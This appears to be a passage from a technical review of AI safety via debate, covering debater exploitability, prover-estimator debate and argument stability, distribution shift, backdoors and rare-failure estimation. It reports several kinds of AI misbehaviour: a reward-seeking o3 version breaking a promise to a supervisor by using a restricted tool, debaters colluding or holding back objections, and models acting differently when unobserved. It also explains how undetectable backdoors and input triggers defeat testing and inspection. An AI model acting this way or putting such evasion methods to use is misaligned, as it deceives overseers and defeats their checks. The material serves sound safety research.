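A developer can test how exploitable Alice is by freezing her and training a new Bob against her. In the original form of debate, where both debaters have the same role, the value of the game is 0.5. If Alice gets 0.50 against her usual Bob and 0.42 against the new one, her exploitability is at least 0.08. With a margin of 0.2, the bound on her rate of wrong answers can then be no lower than 0.08/0.2 = 40%.

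The δ/γ formula needs an upper bound, but the search gives only a lower bound, because a Bob it missed might do better. If the new Bob gains nothing, Alice may be close to optimal play, or the search may have been too weak. A developer could test the search by training versions of Alice with known weaknesses and counting how many of those weaknesses it finds, but real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

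When the debaters have different roles, as in the mathematics experiment, nobody knows the game's value either. The developer can avoid needing it by adding the two debaters' exploitabilities, because the value cancels out. The sum is the most that any Alice can get against the trained Bob, minus the least that any Bob can hold the trained Alice to. But estimating it takes two searches, one for the best Alice and one for the best Bob, and if either search falls short, the estimate is too low.

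Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler check, matching Alice and Bob from each stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages, 5% of the run apart. Alice improved against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently and there was no clear cycling, which suggests that learning had levelled off. This is weak evidence of low exploitability, because neighbouring stages of one run are likely to share the same weaknesses.

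A weak opponent is the easiest problem to detect, since a Bob who trains for longer or starts from a stronger model may win more often. Repeating the training with different random seeds, or having experts suggest objections, can reveal some of what Bob failed to explore. Deliberate avoidance and collusion are harder to detect, because a new Bob that starts from the same model may hold back the same objections. A Bob built on a different developer's model might raise them, but he would have to be about as capable as Alice.

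A developer would also need to estimate the margin. On questions with known answers, they could train Alice to defend wrong answers and record how much reward she gets against the best available Bob. This estimate can be too high or too low, because a better Alice would make the margin smaller and a better Bob could make it larger.

### What reinforcement learning tends to produce

Several papers from 2026 study which traits spread during reinforcement learning, including traits that the reward doesn't target. None of them involved training debaters, but they help predict what kind of debater might result from training.

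Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let each output have a score s for some trait, and let a training step multiply that output's probability by ω. If the trait can be read from the output itself, the step changes the trait's average score by the covariance of ω and s. For example, suppose 20% of Alice's solutions sound very confident. If a training step makes these 10% more likely and the others 2.5% less likely, the share of confident solutions rises to 22%. This can happen even if the judge does not reward confidence, as long as confident solutions are right more often.

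In one of their tests, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each problem came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on giving the right answer. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A debater could similarly learn to rely on the judge's opinions if they are usually right. The equation is exact for each step, but it doesn't predict which traits will correlate with reward in later steps, so it can't establish what training will converge to.

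Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. The aim is to test what have so far been mostly qualitative claims about why traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward, over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Debate training could be diverse in this way. If one judge decides debates about law, medicine and software, knowing the judge's habits helps a debater in all of them, while knowing medicine helps only in some.

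Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence that reward-seeking grew during the training of OpenAI's o3. They studied versions of the model from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. A model that cares only about what its developers want should follow the leadership in both cases.

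One test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it then needed to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates at which the model broke this promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

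The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also followed the grader's preference increasingly often on neutral matters of coding style, although the strength of this trend varied between tests. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preference in coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

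In debate, the judge grades the debaters, and training is supposed to make them pursue its approval, so reward-seeking doesn't invalidate the δ/γ bound. A reward-seeking Alice gives mostly right answers in debates if the margin is positive and exploitability is low, but a negative margin gives her a reason to look for the wrong answers that win.

The results on o3 are more relevant to what happens after training, when the system answers without a debate. An Alice who gives right answers because she expects Bob to attack wrong ones may answer differently when she believes nobody will check. In debates, she would be as exploitable as an Alice who gives right answers in both situations, so we can't tell them apart by measuring exploitability.

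## Guarantees that depend on the stability of arguments

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is designed to keep the margin positive for efficient debaters by changing Bob's task. He estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than finding the flaw in it. Alice gets almost no reward for a wrong answer unless she can show that his estimates are off. But an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn. Some true claims have no such argument, so Alice loses when she defends them.

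### The rules and the payoffs

Suppose Alice claims that most of nine trials of a drug are sound and found that it works. She is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob starts by estimating the probability that the claim is true. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims, here one for each trial. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
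3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. This also determines his estimate for each one.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. The result settles the call that Alice made in step 1.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After d splits, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and that judgment settles Alice's last call. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the judgment, so she can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

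The rounds count down from d to 0. In round k, let p<sub>k</sub> be Bob's estimate for the current claim, and let c<sub>k</sub> be Alice's call, which is +1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. Let m<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the rule returns yes on the drawn answers and 0 if no, and let h be the person's answer in the same form. The designers choose a number ρ ≥ 1 that sets how stable an argument must be.

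| Stage | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|
| Start | 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> if a yes or no drawn with Bob's first estimate matches her answer, otherwise 0 |
| Rounds d to 1 | c<sub>k</sub>(m<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>)/ρ<sup>k</sup> |
| Round 0 | c<sub>0</sub>(h − p<sub>0</sub>) |

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, and the human judgment at the end has the most weight.

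In the middle rounds, Alice gains only by predicting how Bob will contradict himself. If Bob gives the claim a probability of 20%, Alice says this is too low, and his new estimates then imply 70%, she gains 0.5/ρ<sup>k</sup> on average.

### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob must challenge one subclaim, and nine times out of ten he picks a true one.

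In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, can respond to an argument with ten subclaims by saying that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. Since one subclaim is always false, the whole argument always fails, which agrees with his estimate of 0% for the main claim. If Alice, the prover, picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. If she splits the subclaim into ten parts, Bob can repeat the method and give each part 99%.

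Bob needs to give probabilities to combinations because separate estimates are not enough. If the protocol treated his ten estimates of 90% as independent, the argument would succeed in 35% of draws (0.9<sup>10</sup>). Alice could then gain by saying that his 0% estimate of the argument succeeding was too low.

In the same example, Bob is at risk if Alice knows which subclaim is false. She can pick that subclaim, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9 when the person agrees, so she is rewarded for exposing a flaw in her own argument. Bob's estimates must therefore reflect everything that Alice can work out about the subclaims.

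### How much computation Bob needs

The proof makes this precise with outcome indistinguishability, an idea that Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt from work by Dwork and others on prediction. Imagine a tester who sees a question, Bob's estimates and a list of answers to the subclaims. The answers are either the true ones or a random draw from Bob's estimates. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if the average score of every test in a given class differs by less than δ between the two cases:

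|E[f(x, true answers, estimates)] − E[f(x, drawn answers, estimates)]| < δ

The function f is a test with scores between −1 and 1, and x is a random question. The class of tests includes every calculation that determines Alice's payoffs, such as which subclaim she picks and whether she says Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she could gain more than a small amount from Bob's errors, her strategy would provide a test in the class that he fails.

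The proof constructs Bob's estimates by online gradient descent, a method that corrects a prediction slightly after each mistake. The procedure starts with arbitrary estimates and looks for a test that distinguishes them from the truth. If it finds one, it shifts the estimates in the direction the test indicates and looks again. Because online gradient descent has low regret, no such test remains after a number of corrections proportional to 2<sup>q</sup>/δ². Bob then only has to repeat these corrections on each new question, consulting Alice's strategy as he goes.

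Nobody can run this construction, because finding each correction requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training still has to find him. The number of corrections doesn't depend on how many strategies Alice could use, which matters because a large neural network can represent very many.

Indistinguishability holds only on average. Suppose the right answer is yes for 900 of 1,000 questions, and neither debater can tell which. Alice always says yes, and Bob always estimates 90%. Alice then has a 90% chance of the starting payoff on every question, including the 100 she gets wrong. Her average payoff reflects her accuracy, but her payoff on one question is little evidence of whether she was right.

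### What makes an argument stable

If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to hold, and each step has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. Lowering the probability of each step to 99% lowers that of the conclusion to about 37%. By contrast, an average of 100 pieces of evidence falls by only 0.9 percentage points when each piece is lowered by 0.9 points.

Formally, the rule is ρ-stable at this point in the argument if, for every ε above 0 and every joint distribution of answers to the subclaims, it gives the wrong result with probability at most ρε whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

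The definition allows the errors to be correlated in any way, so ρ has to cover the worst case. For a conjunction of 100 true steps, the worst case is to pick one step at random and call it false. Each step is then wrong only 1% of the time, but the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ must be at least 100. In complexity theory, the smallest ρ that works is known as fractional block sensitivity.

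A debate's rule has to return yes or no, so it can't report an average. The stability of a majority vote depends on how close the vote is. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, 17 of them must turn out to be wrong to change the majority. If these errors are spread evenly across the 66 papers, each has a 17/66 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

| Rule | True answers | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
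| All 99 must support the claim | 99 yes | 99 |
| Majority | 99 yes | 2.0 |
| Majority | 66 yes | 3.9 |
| Majority | 55 yes | 9.2 |
| Majority | 50 yes | 50 |

Stability also depends on which side Alice defends. If she argues that a 100-step proof fails because step 40 is false, ρ is only 1, since her conclusion can't be wrong more often than her claim about step 40.

### How stability protects an honest Alice

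A dishonest Bob can deny a true claim and spread his error over the subclaims until each one looks almost right. Stability limits how small he can make these individual errors.

Let e<sub>k</sub> be the distance between Bob's estimate in round k and the truth. An honest Alice who can evaluate every subclaim always calls the direction of his error correctly. In round k she therefore earns (e<sub>k</sub> − f<sub>k</sub>)/ρ<sup>k</sup> on average, where f<sub>k</sub> is the probability that Bob's new estimates lead to the wrong result. By stability, f<sub>k</sub> is at most ρ times his largest error on any subclaim. Alice continues with that subclaim, so f<sub>k</sub> ≤ ρe<sub>k−1</sub>, and her payoff for the round is at least

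e<sub>k</sub>/ρ<sup>k</sup> − e<sub>k−1</sub>/ρ<sup>k−1</sup>.

When we add up rounds d to 1, everything cancels except e<sub>d</sub>/ρ<sup>d</sup> − e<sub>0</sub>. The human judgment in round 0 gives her e<sub>0</sub>, which brings the sum to e<sub>d</sub>/ρ<sup>d</sup>. She also received (1 − e<sub>d</sub>)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average at the start, so her total is at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever Bob does.

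Suppose six of the nine drug trials support Alice's claim. Two of the six would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 3. If the argument has five levels of splitting, all with the same ρ, Bob loses 1/729 if he accepts the true claim and at least 1/243 if he denies it completely.

### The theorems

The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof. A verifier with access to human judgment must be able to check the proof in time polynomial in n, the question's length in bits. Questions come from a distribution μ, and Alice's strategy comes from some class 𝒜.

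- *Completeness:* Suppose that one strategy in 𝒜 can answer the question, all the subclaims and the questions about evidence correctly, on all but a fraction γ of questions. Suppose also that its arguments are ρ-stable at every point a debate might reach, again on all but a fraction γ. If γ is below one half, Alice has a strategy in 𝒜 that earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average against every Bob, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions.
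- *Soundness:* For every Alice in 𝒜 and every η above 0, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. He is a circuit with on the order of q2<sup>3q</sup>nd²/η² gates, each of which may consult a strategy in 𝒜.

Only completeness needs stability. The soundness theorem holds even if Alice's argument is unstable and nobody can evaluate its subclaims.

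A third theorem combines the two for training. It assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds, and that neither can improve their payoff by ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> or more. If the conditions on knowledge and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This is a version of the δ/γ bound for convergence, with a margin of about 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>.

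With the margin of 1/729 from the drug example and ε = 1%, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. This requires training to bring both debaters within about 0.000014 of their best payoffs, and at most one question in 72,900 can lack a stable argument. The theorem therefore depends on stability for almost every question, although soundness holds without it.

The bound on Bob's size is also very large. For a 1,000-bit question with q = 9 and d = 5, it is about 10<sup>23</sup> gates, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant factor, while the complete argument has only 9<sup>5</sup> = 59,049 claims at the bottom. A much smaller Bob might do equally well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound improves on checking everything only when q stays fixed and the argument grows long. If Alice splits a claim into 99 papers at once, the factor 2<sup>3q</sup> alone is about 10<sup>89</sup>.

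The first version of the main theorem, from 2025, was wrong. Its definition of stability limited errors in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to others. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake and corrected it in the 2026 version, which limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability.

### True claims without a stable argument

Suppose an honest Alice defends a true conjunction of 100 steps in a debate with ρ = 3 and a single split. If Bob accepts the claim, she earns 1/9, or about 0.11. But he can deny it and say that exactly one of the 100 steps is false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent with his denial, so Alice gains nothing until the last round. In that round, she shows that a step he gave a 99% probability of being true is true, and earns 0.01.

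If one step were false and Alice didn't know which, she would earn zero on average with the same estimates. The difference between the true and the false argument is only 0.01, far below the 0.11 that a stable argument guarantees, and the protocol rejects both.

Alice needs only one stable argument, even if the claim has many unstable ones, so training encourages her to look for one. If none exists, the designers can set ρ to 100, but her guaranteed payoff then falls from 1/9 to 1/10,000. Training has to detect a payoff that small among much larger random gains and losses.

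Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can recognise this kind of failure because Alice's average payoff falls below the known threshold. A high payoff is harder to interpret because a poorly trained Bob could also produce it.

### Checking stability without knowing the answer

The definition of stability refers to the true answers, which nobody may know. The later protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this difficulty by checking stability at the answers that Alice states. At each level:

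1. Alice splits the claim and answers yes or no to each subclaim. She loses if the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending.
2. Bob calculates the smallest ρ for her stated answers. She loses if it exceeds the limit.
3. The same calculation gives each subclaim a weight. Bob picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues with it.

At the bottom, a person judges the remaining claim. An honest Alice states true answers, so she passes the check whenever her argument is stable. If she lies, the set of subclaims she got wrong must be large enough to change the conclusion. The weights ensure that Bob picks a subclaim from any such set with probability at least 1/ρ.

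For example, if Alice falsely claims that a majority of 99 papers support her and counts 66 in favour, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a wrong one. If she counts only 50 in favour, Bob doesn't have to look at any papers, because her argument fails the stability check.

Over d levels, the chance of exposing a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, or 1 in 64 with ρ = 4 and three levels. The number of repetitions needed therefore grows in proportion to ρ<sup>d</sup>. No protocol can do substantially better, by the same bound from Li and colleagues that requires 800 checks in the 1,000-step argument. In the example above, any protocol needs at least 52 human judgments to be right at least 90% of the time. That is still very few compared with the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the argument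 if each claim splits into 99.

The calculation in step 2 is a linear program with one constraint for every set of answers that could change the conclusion. There can be nearly 2<sup>q</sup> such sets, although for a simple vote the solution follows from symmetry. The check can establish that a majority of 66 to 33 is stable, but it does not test the rule itself, so people must still decide whether a majority of papers is a good reason to believe the claim.

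This Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument but not its subject. He doesn't have to know whether any subclaim is true, and his method works even if Alice knows exactly where the flaw is. A simple program with its own source of random numbers could play his part.

### Do important questions have stable arguments?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant wherever people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They illustrate this with their drug example but give no measurements of real arguments. As with the Lipschitz condition, they argue that a conclusion highly sensitive to imprecise judgments deserves little trust. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for their single-prover protocols, and suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust.

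Another theorem shows that stable arguments exist if every human judgment in an argument has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence. It replaces each judgment with a majority vote among those pieces. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that asking for more judgments is not enough to verify independence, because someone has to know how the evidence arose, for example whether ten studies used the same data.

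The theorem uses an older, two-parameter version of stability, and its construction doesn't seem to satisfy the corrected definition. Suppose a conjunction has 100 steps, each with 11 supporting sources that are all right. Errors could still affect six sources together in one randomly chosen step. Each source would then be wrong with probability 0.01 × 6/11, or about 0.55%, but the conclusion would be wrong every time. This makes ρ about 183, compared with 100 for the original conjunction.

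Voting helps if errors are independent, which is why using a panel for each step reduced the Lipschitz constant in doubly-efficient debate. Under the corrected definition, voting does not help, because Bob can choose estimates in which all the sources for one step fail together. To lower ρ, Alice needs a conclusion that still holds when whole steps fail.

Beth Barnes, who led the experiments with human debaters, raised the most basic objection in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol. She praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She added that it doesn't solve her original examples, because the difficulty was always to accept long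 honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones.

Irving agreed with her assessment. The post itself says the protocol leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of UK AISI's safety case, asked why the work shouldn't change people's views, since many may have thought obfuscation also threatened soundness.

Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still succeed. The first is that obfuscated arguments could be rare in practice, or that the honest side could usually find an argument that is both compact and stable. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence, but she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that learns to translate a language without any translated examples. The second is a protocol that detects when debaters could quickly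 tell which part of an argument contains a flaw. Mathematicians can often locate a flaw this quickly in a proof of a primality test, because they understand the concepts behind each lemma, but they can't in a list of ranges that supposedly contain no factor of a large number.

Irving replied that stability is only one of three requirements. The argument must also be compact, and Alice must be able to answer its subclaims. Without the last requirement, algebraic tricks could turn any problem into one with plenty of independent evidence, but in a form that Alice couldn't evaluate.

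Pfau proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often people can find stable arguments. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

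### When Alice knows more, or the judge is biased

Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from Bob if he can see her reasoning or her context. But if she is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails, because it requires that "B knows what A knows". Whether the trick with secret primes works depends on the same condition, since a copy of Alice with access to her context could tell Bob the primes, but a separate model might have to factor their product.

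Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to disbelieve anything that sounds negative. Suppose people accept "the drug worked in seven of ten patients" but reject "the drug failed in three of ten". If Bob predicts the judge's answer to each, Alice can support the first statement with the second and exploit the contradiction. If he instead keeps his estimates consistent, she can steer the debate to whichever statement the judge gets wrong. Irving agreed that this is a big issue, since such biases can make even the full computation unsafe.

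### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first attempt to train language models with this protocol, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and further runs used models with three and eight billion. Stronger language models replaced the human judge.

Bob trained in every iteration to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and Alice trained in every fifth one. This roughly follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' recommendation to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a Bob who has adapted to her.

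Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, while Alice behaved almost the same as the original model and her average reward was mostly negative. With the two larger models, Bob's errors fluctuated widely and Alice's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

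Guan and Hou see this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through gradient updates. The evidence for this explanation is limited. The models were far weaker than the ones that improved in the mathematics experiments with debate, and even the eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. The debates were also too shallow for serious obfuscation, and training did not directly reward Alice for splitting claims sensibly. Because Alice barely changed, the experiments can't show whether the payoffs would make her honest.

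The theorems assume a rule that correctly turns answers to subclaims into an answer to the claim, but the models in the experiment often failed to produce subclaims to which any such rule could apply. Guan and Hou recommend collecting coherent decompositions and training Bob on them until his probabilities are reliable, and only then training both debaters together and testing them on arguments with hidden flaws.

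## What happens to an average bound when the questions change or are chosen

Suppose a debate system misjudges at most 0.1% of questions on average over μ, the distribution on which its developer tested it. In use, people may ask different questions or look for ones on which it fails. The error rate can then be much higher, depending on how the new questions relate to the old ones.

### Four bounds

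Let e(x) again be the probability that Alice's answer to question x is wrong and the judge accepts it, and let ε be the bound on its average over μ. If no question is more than κ times as likely under the new distribution ν as under μ, then

Σ ν(x)e(x) ≤ κ Σ μ(x)e(x) ≤ κε.

This is the domination condition applied to users' questions instead of debaters' subclaims. Suppose legal questions make up 5% of the test, and a law firm then asks only legal questions, in the same proportions as in the test. Each is now 20 times as likely, so the error rate can rise from 0.1% to 2%, which happens if all the errors were on legal questions.

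If users ask a kind of question that the test never included, no finite κ works, but the total variation distance τ still gives a bound. τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any set of questions. Since e(x) is at most 1, moving a share τ of the probability to other questions raises the average error by at most τ, to at most ε + τ. If 3% of users' questions are of a new kind and the rest match the test, the average error is at most 3.1%. For the law firm, τ is 95%, so this bound is nearly useless.

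The two bounds can be combined. If a share β of users' questions are more than κ times as likely as before, the error is at most κε + β.

Restricting to a subset of questions with total probability α makes each of them 1/α times as likely, so the error on the subset can reach ε/α. If someone sees n sampled questions and picks one, the chance of picking question x is at most the chance that it is among the n, which is at most nμ(x), so the error can reach nε.

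| Change | Bound | Example with ε = 0.1% | Error can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question more than κ times as likely | κε | κ = 20 | 2% |
| Total variation distance τ | ε + τ | τ = 3% | 3.1% |
| Subset with probability α | ε/α | α = 1% | 10% |
| One question picked from n samples | nε | n = 100 | 10% |

If the questions are sampled independently, the chance that at least one of the 100 leads to an error is slightly lower, about 9.5%. With 1,000 questions, it is 63%.

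Selection can undermine an average bound even without malice. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 research plans, a debate evaluates each one, and the developer carries out the plan with the most favourable verdict. If a wrong verdict makes a bad plan look better than every sound one, the developer picks a bad plan whenever any of the 100 verdicts is wrong. Someone who can study the finished system before choosing a question is, in effect, selecting from a very large number of verdicts.

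For questions written in ordinary language, κ can be large even when the change seems slight. If new users use certain words 5% more often, a 100-word question made up of those words becomes about 130 times as likely, assuming the words are independent. Even a small τ can be much larger than ε. If the tested error is one in a million and τ is 0.1%, the error in use can be about 1,000 times as high as in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove a related result about a model's riskiest inputs. Even if two distributions are arbitrarily close by two common statistical measures, the highest risk scores they produce can differ by any amount when the deployment is large enough.

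### Errors tied to a rare signal

Suppose Bob criticises honestly unless the question contains a certain 100-bit code, in which case he concedes. Even if every test question contained a random 100-bit string, running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have given about a 0.03% chance of including the code. This flaw barely changes the average error, but anyone who knows the code can get any wrong answer past Bob.

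Nobody has to plant such a code. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI system that behaves well until it receives a particular input that it expects to see in use. This could be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system thinks somebody will eventually solve. If the testers can't produce that input, they can't find out what the system will do with it.

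*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can build in and hide behaviour of this kind. A backdoor lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly changing its input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company can then sell customers a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

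They prove two main theorems:

- *Against testing:* Assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Then a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The altered model looks for a valid digital signature in its input, which only someone with the key can produce.
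- *Against inspection:* Assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard in the worst case. Then a trainer can add a backdoor to a network trained by a method called random Fourier features so that no efficient procedure can tell it from a clean one, even with access to all its weights and training data. The trainer follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with its random numbers.

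The first theorem's construction leaves the signature check visible to someone who reads the model's code. The second theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, and it is unknown whether anything similar holds for large language models. Further training is not a reliable remedy, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it.

A clean model and its backdoored copy have practically the same average error on the tested distribution. A bound that holds for one therefore holds for the other, and a larger test would not turn it into a worst-case bound. Under the conditions of the second theorem, examining the weights would not help either.

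### Recognising the signal when it appears

A developer might not need to find the signal in advance if a monitor could recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean model from some class of models.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
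3. The attacker chooses a second model from the class. It must differ from the clean one on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the second model with the trigger, and must say which.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The best defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of losing proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, capped at one half. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the size of the largest set of inputs on which its models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

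The winning method is to train fresh models on small samples of the given model's answers, then take a vote among their answers on the input in question. If ε is small enough, most of these samples contain no altered answers, so the vote usually recovers the clean model's answer. If the given model's answer differs from the vote, the input is probably the trigger. The method in the proof takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

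However, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching an endpoint 40 or more questions deep. To change the answer on very few inputs, an attacker needs an endpoint that deep, so the defender only has to check how many questions the tree asked.

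A low average error therefore lets a monitor catch the exceptions if the model is simple or easy to relearn, but not in general. The theorems also apply to debate only by analogy. In the game, the attacker has to cope with a random trigger. If a debater learned on its own to behave badly in certain circumstances, the trigger would come from training instead, and Christiano and colleagues point out that relearning the model by a similar process might reproduce the fault. But the developer would have a complete record of the training, which might be enough to reveal the trigger.

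### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A large κ requires a very small ε. To keep the error below 1% when κ is one million, ε must be below one in 100 million. By the 3/n calculation, showing this would take a test of 300 million labelled questions with no errors. Several groups have looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything a model could meet in use. This keeps κ finite, though possibly enormous. Their experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random sequences of Python tokens. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction. They found the true probabilities by running each model on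 about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution, and studied tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods they tested had to estimate these probabilities using at most 65,536 runs.

One type of method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If the event occurs in 1% of these draws, and the inputs that cause it are 10,000 times as common as in the original distribution, the estimate is one in a million. The other type, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and calculates how often the event would occur under that distribution, so it doesn't need an input that causes the event. The better version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion,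 but assumes that the two parts are independent.

Both types did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest events because it never found an input that caused them. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, which is the safer mistake for a soundness bound. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event through a series of more common steps. It was less biased, but it badly underestimated some events because the real activations didn't follow the distribution it assumed.

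These experiments all concern single tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a fixed question is to produce a harmful response of any length. They alter a model's activations to make harmful responses common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Similarly, running one debate per question can miss a small but nonzero e(x).

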